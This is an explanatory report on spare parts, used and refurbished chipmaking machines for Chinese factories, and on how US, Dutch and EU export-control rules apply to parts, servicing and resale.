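# Spare parts, used chipmaking machines and refurbishment for China's chip factories

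## Why chip factories need spare parts, and where used machines come from

A chip factory, or fab, uses specialised machines to turn discs of silicon, called wafers, into integrated circuits through hundreds of steps. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a testimony to Congress, puts these machines at 70 to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory. McGuire worked on US export controls at the White House and the State Department, and his testimony argues for tightening them. The machines run day and night, and some of their parts wear out within weeks, but many of the machines keep working for decades under two or three owners.

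Chip factories support a large trade in replacement parts, repair work and second-hand equipment. Most of it is legal and routine. The United States and several allies now restrict which new machines Chinese factories may buy. Governments have taken an interest in the trade because a factory that cannot order a new machine may still find a used one, or keep its existing machines running with parts from a dealer. Whether governments police this trade less closely than sales of new machines depends largely on what is being sold.

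Four kinds of machine matter most. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern through a lens onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. An etching machine then removes material wherever the coating leaves it exposed, and a deposition machine lays down thin films, one layer of atoms at a time in the most delicate work. Inspection and measuring machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one beneath. By McGuire's count, five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In the parts trade, the company that designed and built a machine is called its "original manufacturer".

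Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines pattern most layers of every modern chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength to pattern the finest layers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The most advanced lithography machines that China can buy are therefore immersion DUV machines, which use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

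### The working life of an etching machine

Inside an etching machine, a robot puts the wafer into a low-pressure chamber, where electrical power turns gas into a plasma, a cloud of charged particles. *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) describes how ions then accelerate towards the wafer and remove material from it, partly by impact and partly by chemical reaction.

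The ions also wear away parts of the chamber. Electrical conditions change abruptly at the wafer's edge, which bends the paths of the ions. A focus ring around the wafer evens this out, but the ions erode it. *Effects of the focus ring on uniformity in capacitively coupled plasma etching reactors*, a physics conference abstract, starts from the need to keep ion bombardment of the ring as weak as possible. The showerhead, a disc above the wafer, lets gas in through tiny holes. The ring gets thinner and the holes get wider and less even, until a technician has to replace both parts.

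Estimates of how often that happens vary. Semicorex's *Silicon Components for Dry Etching* gives two to four weeks. Semicera's *Ideal Material for Focus Rings in Plasma Etching Equipment* gives 10 to 12 days for a silicon ring and 15 to 20 for a silicon carbide ring, which is two to three times the price. Both companies sell these parts, and Semicera has an obvious interest in making silicon look short-lived. Still, their estimates are fairly close, and imply that a chamber uses roughly 13 to 36 rings a year. Opening the chamber takes up production time, so technicians change the other worn parts on the same visit. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Lam has built a mobile robot to fit consumable parts in chambers that need maintenance every month.

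In its report for 2023, Lam Research counted about 84,000 of its chambers installed in customers' factories, including some for deposition rather than etching.

Rings, nozzles and chamber windows are fairly simple shapes made from difficult materials, and many firms can make them. The ceramics company CoorsTek sells all of these under its own name. The vacuum pump that empties the chamber and the power supply that sustains the plasma last much longer than these parts and fail less predictably, but the chamber cannot run without them. Specialists make both. *Global Semiconductor Equipment Spare Parts Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025*, a market survey, includes the pump makers Ebara and Pfeiffer Vacuum and the power supply makers Comdel and Trumpf among its suppliers. An etching machine contains many parts that its manufacturer bought from other firms, so a factory that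 needs a new pump may not have to get it from the machine's manufacturer.

### The working life of a DUV scanner

A scanner is a lithography machine that moves the wafer and the patterned plate past the lens together while a laser fires pulses of light through the plate. The laser wears more steadily than the other parts, because each pulse comes from an electrical discharge that erodes the electrodes in its gas chamber, and the ultraviolet light slowly damages the optics. Engineers therefore measure the laser's age in pulses.

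Cymer (2017), a laser maker in San Diego that ASML owns, gave the usual interval for its earlier immersion lasers as 30 billion pulses, or seven to eight months in a busy factory. A new package of chamber and optics extended this to 40 billion, or about ten months at the same pace, but Cymer offered it only to customers on its own service programme. The other supplier is Gigaphoton of Japan, whose lasers ASML also accepts for its scanners (Silicon Semiconductor, *ASML qualifies Gigaphoton ArF Excimer laser for lithography*). For one Gigaphoton model, *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* gives a life of 70 billion pulses for the chamber and 110 billion for the optical module that narrows the light's range of wavelengths. At the rate Cymer's figures imply, roughly four billion pulses a month, the chamber would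 last about a year and a half and the module a little over two years. These figures come from the late 2010s, and current lasers may well do better.

The rest of the scanner has no set replacement dates like a focus ring's, and public failure rates for its parts are very hard to find. These parts include the wafer stage, a table that carries the wafer under the lens, accelerating sharply and positioning it to within a few nanometres, and the sensors that track position. They also include the lens, which comes from the German company Zeiss, on which ASML's output partly depends, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The cost of a failure is better known. ASML's *Customer support* page says a stopped machine costs thousands of euros a minute, and even one thousand a minute would come to more than €1.4 million a day. ASML therefore keeps spare parts close to its customers and claims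 to meet over 99% of requests within 24 hours. A buyer who has to go through dealers competes with factories that get this service.

### One wafer stage under several names

The trade's terms describe what happens to an item more than the item itself. A wafer stage, for example, is a subcomponent when a supplier sells it to a toolmaker building a new machine, but a spare part when it goes to a factory whose own stage has failed. A spare part is a replacement for a piece of a machine already installed. Consumable parts are only those spare parts that wear out in normal use and that factories replace on a schedule, like the focus ring, so the wafer stage is not one.

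Fitting the new stage is a repair if it restores the scanner's former performance. It is an upgrade if the stage comes from a later model and makes the scanner faster or more accurate than when ASML sold it, though the two jobs may look the same from the outside. "Servicing" covers the labour and know-how needed to maintain, calibrate and repair an installed machine and support its software.

If the factory closes the line, the stage leaves inside a used machine, which a new owner buys as is. If someone first takes the machine apart, repairs and tests it, and restores it to a stated specification, the new owner gets a refurbished machine, which may still contain the same stage. A dealer can also remove the stage and sell it alone if nobody wants the whole scanner, and it becomes a spare part again. A customs officer could not tell most of these cases apart by looking at the stage, but export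 rules treat some of them differently.

### Why machines outlive their first owner

A factory usually retires a machine because its own needs have moved on, long before the machine stops working. Hofman (2021), in *Three decades of PAS 5500*, an article for ASML's website, traced one case. The PAS 5500 is the family of lithography machines that ASML launched in 1991. In the mid-1990s the American memory maker Micron bought an early PAS 5500/200 and used it for the most demanding layers of its chips, with details down to 0.35 micrometres. As newer machines arrived, Micron moved its older ones to easier layers. Then, from 2000, the industry went over from wafers 200 mm across to wafers of 300 mm, which the PAS 5500 cannot handle, and Micron sold off its 200 mm equipment over the following years. An investment bank with a leasing and resale business found the machine a second owner around 2011.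 Later it came back to ASML, which refurbished it, upgraded it to a model that prints details of 0.28 micrometres, and sold it to a company making chips for virtual reality. (This particular machine prints with light of a longer wavelength than DUV. The same family has DUV models too.)

Hofman presents this as a normal working life for a machine. A leading chipmaker typically uses a lithography system for 10 to 15 years, then sells it to a maker of sensors, radio chips or other products that do not need the finest patterns. The industry calls this the equipment cascade. The second-hand end of the cascade remains important. In its annual report for 2025, ASML estimated that PAS 5500s produce around two-thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones.

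ASML (2023) reported that 95% of the systems it had sold in the past 30 years were still active. For the PAS 5500 family alone, Hofman put the share at more than 90% in 2021, and the 2025 annual report says "nearly all". These are the company's own counts, and Hofman's includes machines of which only the core survives, reused in another machine. Even allowing for considerable overcounting, most of the lithography machines ASML has ever sold are still active and need parts.

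Old machines are hard to keep running, even for the company that built them. Electronic components go out of production, suppliers end their support, and the engineers who understood the design retire. ASML has run a programme for about ten years to deal with these problems in its PAS 5500 family. It redesigns critical electronics, recovers lost documentation and resorts to reverse engineering to support the machines until at least 2035. Independent repairers face the same problems but don't have ASML's archive.

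### How ASML refurbishes a machine

Since 1997, ASML has bought back PAS 5500s that customers no longer need, according to its *Refurbished systems* page. The machines go to factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands, where engineers take each one apart into modules, then clean, inspect and, where necessary, repair them. An earlier version of the page adds that they test each module separately before reassembling the machine. The rebuilt machine has to meet its original specifications, and ASML then gives it a new warranty. Hofman notes that buyers of unrefurbished machines get neither the guarantee of original specifications nor the full warranty.

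Machines are often refurbished and upgraded in the same visit. While a machine is in pieces, ASML can convert it into a different model, change the wavelength it prints with, or adapt it to an unusual kind of wafer. Every PAS 5500 that ASML has sold as new since 2009 has an old core.

The company now also refurbishes early machines of the TWINSCAN XT and NXT lines, the DUV generations that followed. It uses predefined instructions and validated parts to bring each machine to an agreed level of performance, and applies the same acceptance tests as for comparable machines. This step matters because TWINSCANs handle 300 mm wafers and the NXT line includes immersion machines.

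ASML sells refurbished machines in modest numbers. By 2021 it had refurbished and resold well over 500 PAS 5500s, and in 2025 it sold 27 refurbished lithography systems and 300 new ones, as heise online reported. Owners can also sell used machines directly or through dealers, so ASML's sales are only part of the used market.

Single parts go through a similar process. *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* (Middleton, 2023) describes how ASML and its Dutch supplier Lamers rebuild the module that regulates gas flows into DUV machines, which saves €40,000 to €50,000 each time. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation* gives a re-use rate of 90% in 2025 for parts returned by customers and its own factories. ASML routinely uses refurbished parts and holds them to the same standard as new ones, so a second-hand part is not suspicious in itself.

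### Who sells and who buys

The original manufacturers are the most visible sellers, and this is a big business for them. In the quarter to June 2026, Lam Research (2026) earned $2.47 billion of its $6.72 billion revenue, or 37%, from spare parts, service, upgrades and its Reliant line of equipment for less advanced production. The share from parts and service alone is lower, because that figure includes Reliant machines.

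Some parts makers supply the original manufacturers, some sell directly to factories, and many do both. Distributors stock and resell parts, with or without the manufacturer's authorisation. One example is CE-MAT, an ordinary German firm whose trade-fair entry, *Spare Parts for Dry Etch, CVD and PVD Tools*, offers quartz, silicon and ceramic parts for Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron chambers. The parts are made by manufacturers in Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and customers need only the original part number to get a quotation. CE-MAT lists the major chipmakers in Germany as its customers. Buyers of consumable parts may therefore have little need for the original manufacturer.

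Used machines reach the market when chipmakers clear out old production lines, as Micron did. Some chipmakers sell the machines to the original manufacturer, some hire a leasing or remarketing firm, and others use brokers. Brokers either buy and resell machines and parts made by others, or bring sellers and buyers together.

Most buyers in China are ordinary factories making chips for cars, appliances and phones. China accounted for 36.5% of world sales of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to industry figures reported by TrendForce, and Chinese toolmakers met only about 23% of the country's demand. The foreign machines China bought will need parts for years.

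US rules bar most supplies to a smaller group of restricted factories without a licence. A factory can be restricted because it makes advanced chips, or because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has put it on its Entity List of organisations that are usually refused licences. According to McGuire, three of China's four largest chipmakers (the contract manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and Huawei) were on the list in November 2025, but the fourth, the memory maker CXMT, was not. Many affiliated factories were also missing from the list, including some of Huawei's that McGuire noted are across the street from listed ones.

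Chinese toolmakers are the third kind of customer. They want subcomponents for the machines they build. Designers often make machines that can accept modules from competing suppliers, so a toolmaker that loses an American source can sometimes switch to a Japanese one. BIS has also listed most of the large Chinese toolmakers.

The same part can reach any of these buyers, and whether the sale is legal depends on the route. A sale to an ordinary factory is usually lawful. A sale to a restricted factory may also be lawful, through a gap in the rules, if the seller's country does not prohibit it and US law does not apply. Diversion occurs when a controlled item goes to a user or use other than the one the parties declared or the authorities permitted.

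Only a fairly small part of this trade matters for AI chips. Advanced chips are made only on 300 mm wafers, so the PAS 5500, a well-known machine on the used market, can't be used to make AI processors. Without EUV, Chinese factories depend on immersion DUV scanners for chips of the 7-nanometre generation, and McGuire thinks it likely that these include some AI chips. McGuire, who wants ASML's servicing stopped, judges that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without it, and that with continued servicing by allied firms China may keep its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* also mentions reports that grey-market suppliers are upgrading some of the older DUV machines in China. For AI, a replacement stage or laser chamber for an immersion scanner already in China may therefore matter more than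 a large shipment of used 200 mm machines.

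## What US rules say about parts, used machines and repair

Under US law, a seller may need a licence to send a replacement pump to a Chinese chip factory, depending on the kind of pump, the buyer, the chips the buyer makes and, if the pump comes from outside the United States, its country of origin. The United States has added these rules in stages since 2018, and a sale needs a licence if any one of them requires it. Nearly all of the rules are in BIS's Export Administration Regulations, which are good evidence of what the United States forbids but not of how many sellers comply.

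### New and used machines

The regulations have no separate category for used machines. The control list describes a machine by what it can do. BIS (2023) quotes an entry from the previous year's rules, which covered machines that can deposit cobalt or tungsten while leaving no gap wider than 3 nanometres in the metal. A machine that fits such a description needs a licence for China whether it is new or used, and so does an old machine that fits it only after an upgrade.

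The rules also cover resale inside China. When BIS was revising them in 2023, a commenter warned that Chinese chipmakers could sell part or all of a production line to a company making military products. BIS agreed that such transfers were a concern, but said its rules and licence conditions already required authorisation for them.

BIS was less convincing on how it would find out. It pointed to the manufacturers' staff, who typically work on site and help run the machines, and to import certificates that China issues for certain licences. But a machine bought from a broker may well come without those staff, and US rules had already driven American engineers out of China's advanced factories. The law treats new and used machines alike, but the checks BIS described work best when the manufacturer makes the sale.

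### Machines and parts that need a licence for all of China

The US requires a licence to supply some machines to any buyer in China. According to McGuire, this country-wide control covers a set of tools necessary for advanced chips, including EUV machines, and sophisticated components "specially designed" for those tools. The control is fairly easy to apply because the buyer's identity doesn't matter, and McGuire would like to extend it to every machine that handles 300 mm wafers. It currently leaves out some DUV scanners and other equipment useful for both old and new chips, which the US rules restrict only for certain factories.

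The export licence for a complete machine normally covers the parts inside it, such as pumps. When a part is shipped alone as a spare, the rules that apply depend on its own classification. For many parts, that classification depends on whether they meet the definition of "specially designed".

The regulations define "specially designed" in two steps. The first covers any part or component for use in or with a listed machine, and any item that, as a result of its development, has the particular properties that bring it up to the listed performance. The second excludes many of these parts. Screws, washers, springs and similar hardware never count as specially designed. A part is also excluded if it has the same function and performance as a part used in an uncontrolled machine already in production, and an equivalent shape and fit. The second step also excludes a part if its developers intended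 it from the start for both controlled and uncontrolled machines and have documents from that time to prove it.

A wafer stage that fits only a controlled scanner therefore needs a licence for any Chinese buyer. A vacuum pump that its maker sells for both old and new etching machines probably doesn't, and most Chinese factories can buy it legally. A broker may not know which case applies, because the answer can depend on the part's design history, which the manufacturer knows but the part number doesn't show.

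### Advanced factories and the Entity List

Under a stricter rule, US suppliers need a licence to send any tool, even a simple one, to a factory that makes advanced chips. According to McGuire, "advanced" means logic chips of the 14/16-nanometre generation or better, DRAM memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory above a set number of layers. The rule applies even if the factory isn't on any list, so the seller needs to know what the factory makes. McGuire thought this made the rule much harder to enforce at CXMT, which was still unlisted at the time.

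A seller's ignorance is not always a defence. Some Chinese chipmakers have built a factory for older chips beside an advanced one and joined the two with a "wafer bridge". *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 US rules by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that BIS now treats such a physical connection as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead. The rules also give a company one business day to notify BIS if it learns that a customer is using covered equipment for advanced chips.

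The Entity List is simpler in principle, since the seller only has to look up a name. A supplier needs a licence to sell a listed company almost anything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary parts that aren't on the control list. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List in December 2024.

Factories on the list can sometimes still get supplies. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of toolmakers' sales to China, found that BIS listed SMIC in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy and then granted licences for equipment. According to McGuire, several SMIC subsidiaries still had easier terms than their parent in November 2025. The December 2024 rules also created a licence exception that lets companies supply certain restricted factories for the production of older chips.

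BIS can also restrict sales to a factory without publishing anything. In April 2026 it sent letters to several large American equipment firms, ordering them to stop sales to certain factories of the chipmaker Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, relays this from Reuters. Such a letter binds only the companies that receive it, so a small broker that doesn't get one can keep selling the same kind of part unless another rule applies.

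### Repair by Americans

Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the machine they work on is foreign. The rule immediately affected companies with American staff. ASML told its US employees to stop supporting certain Chinese factories. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* quotes the company as including citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States in that group. The South China Morning Post reported that Lam Research and KLA pulled American engineers off equipment at Chinese customers including YMTC. McGuire writes that all US companies ended on-site and remote maintenance at the advanced factories.

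BIS softened the rule a year later, saying it did not want to make it unduly hard for Americans to work for companies based in the United States or close allied countries, which would include ASML and Tokyo Electron. American firms can still service machines in unlisted factories that make only older chips.

The rule for Americans never covered a Dutch engineer who lives in China and works for ASML. Rhodium Group points out that BIS cannot make a matching "foreign persons" rule, so it has to control foreigners' work indirectly, through the goods they handle.

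### Machines and parts made outside the United States

American goods stay under US jurisdiction wherever they go. For foreign-made goods, BIS needs some link to the United States.

US rules can apply to a foreign-made machine because of its American parts. Under the de minimis test, a machine bound for China is normally covered only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. BIS has removed this allowance for certain equipment. In October 2023 it set the threshold at 0% for one class of DUV scanner, which Rhodium Group interprets as a way to force the Netherlands to tighten its own controls.

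The other link is American technology. A foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that companies abroad make with US technology, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced two of these for chipmaking equipment:

- The equipment rule covers a fairly narrow set of advanced machines going to any buyer in China.
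- The "Footnote 5" rule takes its name from a note beside certain entries on the Entity List. It covers a much wider range of machines, components and accessories, but only for the organisations with that note. There were sixteen at first, including Huawei-connected factories, SMIC subsidiaries and research centres.

As McGuire summarises the test for both, a foreign product is under US jurisdiction if it has any US content, or contains anything made directly with US technology or equipment, such as a chip from a factory that uses American tools. Every modern chipmaking machine contains such a chip, so toolmakers can hardly avoid US jurisdiction by redesigning their machines. It is less clear whether the rules cover simple spare parts. A ceramic ring, for example, contains no chip, and its status depends on the technology and the plant used to make it.

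The rules closed a gap that had let foreign subsidiaries of US toolmakers, some of them in Singapore and Malaysia, keep selling to Chinese factories that their parent companies could not supply. McGuire sees signs of success in US toolmakers' slower sales to restricted factories over the following three months. But three months is a short period, and the factories had spent the two years before it stockpiling.

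Neither rule applies to foreign-made goods from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, two of the most important sources of machines and parts. South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia were not on the exempt list in December 2024, so the rules apply to covered goods from there. A speaker in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, a ChinaTalk policy interview, said the exemption was a political choice, because the law would have let Washington apply the rules to Japan and the Netherlands but the Biden administration didn't want to impose controls on its partners.

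### The suspended 50% rule

Entity List restrictions apply to the names and addresses on the list. They have not traditionally extended to a listed company's subsidiaries, and large Chinese groups have many subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS tried to change this with its affiliates rule. BIS (2025) describes the rule as automatically extending the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed companies hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

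The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. The extension is part of a trade truce. China extended the suspension of several of its own measures by two months at the same time, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, from the law firm Fenwick, explains that during the suspension the list-based restrictions cover only listed entities and addresses.

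Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover some of the factories that worry McGuire. He describes several as "affiliated" with Huawei or SMIC, and the rule would not apply to an affiliate in which the listed group holds less than half of the shares.

### One pump, four buyers

An ordinary vacuum pump made in the United States fits many kinds of machine, so it is not specially designed for a controlled one, and the control list doesn't restrict its sale to China as a whole. The table shows how US law usually treats sales of this pump to four buyers, compared with sales of similar pumps from Japan and South Korea that have very little American content.

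| Buyer in China | US-made pump, from any seller | Japanese pump, sold from Japan | South Korean pump, sold from South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted factory making older chips | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Listed factory | Licence, usually refused | No licence | Licence if the factory has the Footnote 5 mark and the rule covers this type of pump |
| Unlisted sister company making older chips | No licence while the 50% rule is suspended | No licence | No licence |
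| Chinese toolmaker | Licence if listed, as most large ones are | No licence | No licence |

An unlisted factory, which is the ordinary case, can buy the pump freely unless the seller knows it is meant for a forbidden use or another destination. A listed factory needs a licence for the same pump, even to use it in its oldest machine.

The sister company can legally buy the pump even if a listed company owns all of it. TrendForce notes that Chinese groups have been able to buy equipment through unlisted older-technology factories and then change its use within the group. The sale is lawful if the pump stays with the sister company, but it is diversion if the seller knows that the pump will go on to the listed factory, even though the paperwork can be identical. If the 50% rule returns in January 2027, sales to this sister company will need a licence in either case.

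The toolmaker wants the pump as a subcomponent. According to Rhodium Group, AMEC was the one prominent Chinese toolmaker that BIS had left off the Entity List in December 2024. An unlisted toolmaker may still have trouble buying the pump, because the regulations separately control goods for developing and producing chipmaking equipment. Whether that control applies depends on the pump's exact classification.

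### The same pump from a broker abroad

If a broker in Japan buys the American pump from a factory that is closing and offers it to the same four buyers, the answers in the table's US column don't change. US law treats the sale as a re-export, so the broker needs a licence wherever the original maker would have needed one. The 33-country exemption doesn't apply because it covers only foreign-made goods. BIS does pursue foreign firms over such transfers. In January 2026 it fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million after Exyte's Shanghai affiliate admitted causing an illegal transfer of items under US jurisdiction, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

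A different rule applies if the broker's pump is still inside a used Japanese etching machine. The machine is foreign-made, so the pump counts only as part of its American content. If the controlled part of that content is worth no more than 25% of the machine's value, and no stricter rule applies, the machine can leave Japan with the pump inside without a US licence. If the broker removes the pump and sells it separately, it counts as an American product again and may need a licence even though the whole machine would not.

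Brokers can avoid most of these questions by selling a pump that isn't American. An ordinary Entity List entry does not restrict foreign-made goods outside US jurisdiction. The Footnote 5 rule does, but it exempts allied countries. McGuire says allies restrict components for China only when those are specially designed for machines under country-wide control. This is the widest legal gap in the US rules on parts. A listed factory that can't buy an American pump can often buy a Japanese one without either side breaking US law.

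### General Prohibition 10

The rules so far apply to a sale or transfer, while General Prohibition 10 applies to what happens afterwards. Anyone who knows that someone has broken the regulations in connection with an item may not buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service it. The prohibition applies to foreigners as well as Americans, as long as the item is under US jurisdiction. "Knowledge" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoids finding out.

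If the American pump reaches a listed factory through a false declaration, a Japanese technician who knows this breaks US law by replacing its bearing a year later, even if the new bearing is Japanese. BIS therefore has some power over anyone who repairs an unlawfully exported American machine, although it has no general power over foreign repairers.

McGuire wants BIS to use this power on a much larger scale. He proposes that BIS publish guidance concluding that any Footnote 5 factory has probably acquired machines and components in violation of export controls, is probably making chips in violation of them, or both. The guidance would put everyone on notice. BIS could then use General Prohibition 10, without a new law, to require a licence from any firm in the world that services machines in those factories, with an exemption for allies that impose equivalent limits.

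In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Chiu (2026) also argues that existing US rules offer a response to continued servicing. His concern, slightly different from McGuire's, is that foreign servicing speeds up China's work on its own immersion lithography machines, the first of which might reach leading chipmakers by the end of 2026. Until those work well, China's advanced chipmaking depends on just 343 DUV machines, by his count.

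BIS has already issued a worldwide warning based on suspicion about a whole class of goods, as McGuire wants it to do for factories. In May 2025 it warned companies in the United States and abroad that advanced Chinese AI chips, including various Huawei Ascend models, were likely to have been designed or produced in violation of US export rules. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) presents this as an application of General Prohibition 10. Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* reads the guidance as in effect requiring a licence for any use of these chips, and adds that even financing or services related to them could be a violation.

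However, the precedent fits factories less well than chips. With an Ascend chip, the suspected violation concerns the chip itself, so anyone who uses the chip is using the suspect item. A factory contains thousands of separate items. If ASML delivered a scanner lawfully under a Dutch licence, the scanner does not become unlawful because an American etching machine in the same factory was exported illegally. McGuire would have to justify applying his presumption to every machine in the factory, and the presumption looks weakest for Dutch and Japanese machines, whose servicing he most wants to stop.

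His case is stronger where a foreign machine contains American parts shipped separately. If a Cymer laser chamber shipped from San Diego for an ASML scanner reached a restricted factory without the necessary licence, General Prohibition 10 would plausibly bar an ASML engineer who knew this from working on the laser. It is less clear whether the prohibition would extend to the same scanner's lens or stage. BIS would also need either evidence about individual parts, which it may not have, or a presumption that a foreign company could challenge with its own delivery records.

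BIS has not always sounded sure of its power over foreign servicing. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of the agency, was negotiating with allies to get them to curb their companies' repair work in China. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quotes him as saying that the two sides were still working out what legal authorities the allies had. But the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips relayed reports that Washington had threatened to stop the servicing itself if the Netherlands and Japan did not, so some officials evidently thought they had a legal route.

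Allies would object to guidance under General Prohibition 10. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that his government opposes the extraterritorial reach of the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines. If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), which cites Bloomberg and Reuters. The guidance would put Dutch engineers under US law in much the same way, and would probably get the same response.

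AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, a think tank report, agrees with McGuire and recommends limits on ASML's servicing of immersion machines already in China. Others question whether stopping the servicing is wise. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography writer @lithos_graphein (2026) complains that neither government nor the press has addressed what would happen to some 350 of these machines if ASML had to stop servicing them. The legal argument doesn't depend on these consequences.

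On balance, General Prohibition 10 gives BIS a good basis for acting against the repair of particular machines and parts that it can show were exported unlawfully. Using it to stop all foreign servicing at a factory would require a much bolder reading of the rule. That might still work without being tested in court, since many companies would rather stop servicing the factory than risk a US penalty.

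### The "loophole" guidance of 2026

Commerce's guidance of 31 May 2026, which news reports described as closing a chip loophole, does not cover chipmaking machines. It confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the requirement had existed since 2023 and the guidance only clarified it (Tolomia, 2026). BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, confirms that the guidance covers AI chips and products containing them. China's commerce ministry condemned the guidance as an abuse of export controls, according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (Yan, 2026), a report on a Chinese government news site.

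In the guidance, BIS (2026) wrote that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations do not have to stop using, storing or servicing their advanced chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) interprets this as a limited exemption from General Prohibition 10. If so, BIS evidently believes that the prohibition could otherwise apply to routine servicing by companies that played no part in the original violation, which supports McGuire's reading of the law. It also shows that BIS is prepared not to enforce the prohibition when doing so would disrupt too many businesses.

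A larger rule followed on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the rule's main changes: licences for data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power, new licence requirements for AI chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and stricter checks on who designed a chip. None of the listed changes concerns spare parts, used machines or servicing chipmaking equipment.

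## Rules in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the US bill to align them

The United States exempts most goods made in the Netherlands and Japan from its foreign direct product rules, so a dealer there who sells locally made parts to China mainly has to follow Dutch or Japanese law. Dealers in South Korea and Taiwan have to follow both American and local rules. All four governments decide which machines to control largely by type and performance, and a used machine needs the same licence as a new one. Their rules differ more on parts, repair and how much the seller has to find out about the buyer.

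The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press these governments to copy the American restrictions. If they refused, the US would impose the restrictions itself. In early December 2026, the bill was about to become part of the annual defence bill.

### The Netherlands

Since September 2023 Dutch exporters have needed a national licence for the more accurate immersion DUV scanners. The regulation sets the threshold by overlay, the precision with which a scanner aligns each layer of a chip with the one below. The threshold was initially 1.5 nanometres or less. In September 2024 the government raised it to 2.4 nanometres, which brought in two older models, the TWINSCAN NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The rules also cover certain deposition machines and, since April 2025, some measuring and inspection equipment. In November 2025 the EU added much of this equipment to its common control list,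 so a dealer in Germany now faces similar controls.

The Dutch rules don't single out China. The government called the 2024 measure country-neutral in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament. The current trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), said in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* that officials judge each application on its merits and that export control is not an export ban.

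The EU entry for chipmaking equipment also covers components specially designed for a listed machine, and matching entries cover software. A wafer stage made only for the NXT:1980i therefore needs a licence, as it would under US rules, and a software update may need one too.

Dutch law applies when an item leaves the Netherlands, so a Dutch factory that sells a second-hand NXT:1980i to China needs the same licence as ASML would for a new one. If a Korean factory sells the same model to China, the machine does not pass through Dutch customs, and EU law has no general equivalent of the American rules on re-exports. The Dutch government can attach conditions to the original licence, but these are probably hard to enforce once the machine has been resold.

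Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, repair and maintenance count as "technical assistance". The provider needs a licence only in certain cases, mainly if the authorities have warned them that the machine will be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. The regulation also exempts the minimum work needed to install, maintain or repair a machine that was exported under licence. So an ASML engineer can usually recalibrate a scanner in China without a licence for the work itself, even if a new stage they bring with them needs one.

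A dealer who applies for a licence has to tell the authorities who will use the machine and for what. For an unlisted part, the dealer normally needs a licence only after learning that it is meant for weapons or military use. Brokers have similar freedom even with listed machines. For example, someone in Eindhoven who arranges the sale of a used scanner from South Korea to China generally needs no EU licence unless the authorities have warned them about the end use.

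Upgrades seem to face a tighter limit. According to press reports, the Dutch government lets ASML maintain immersion scanners in China as long as the work doesn't improve their overlay or raise their throughput (wafers processed per hour) by more than 1%. For a scanner that processes 275 wafers an hour, 1% is fewer than three wafers. The 1% limit probably comes from conditions in ASML's licences, which the government doesn't publish.

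If the reports are right, ASML can use the limit as a practical way to tell a repair from an upgrade when a replacement part comes from a later model. But a condition in ASML's licence binds only ASML, so it would not stop an independent firm in China from fitting a second-hand stage bought elsewhere.

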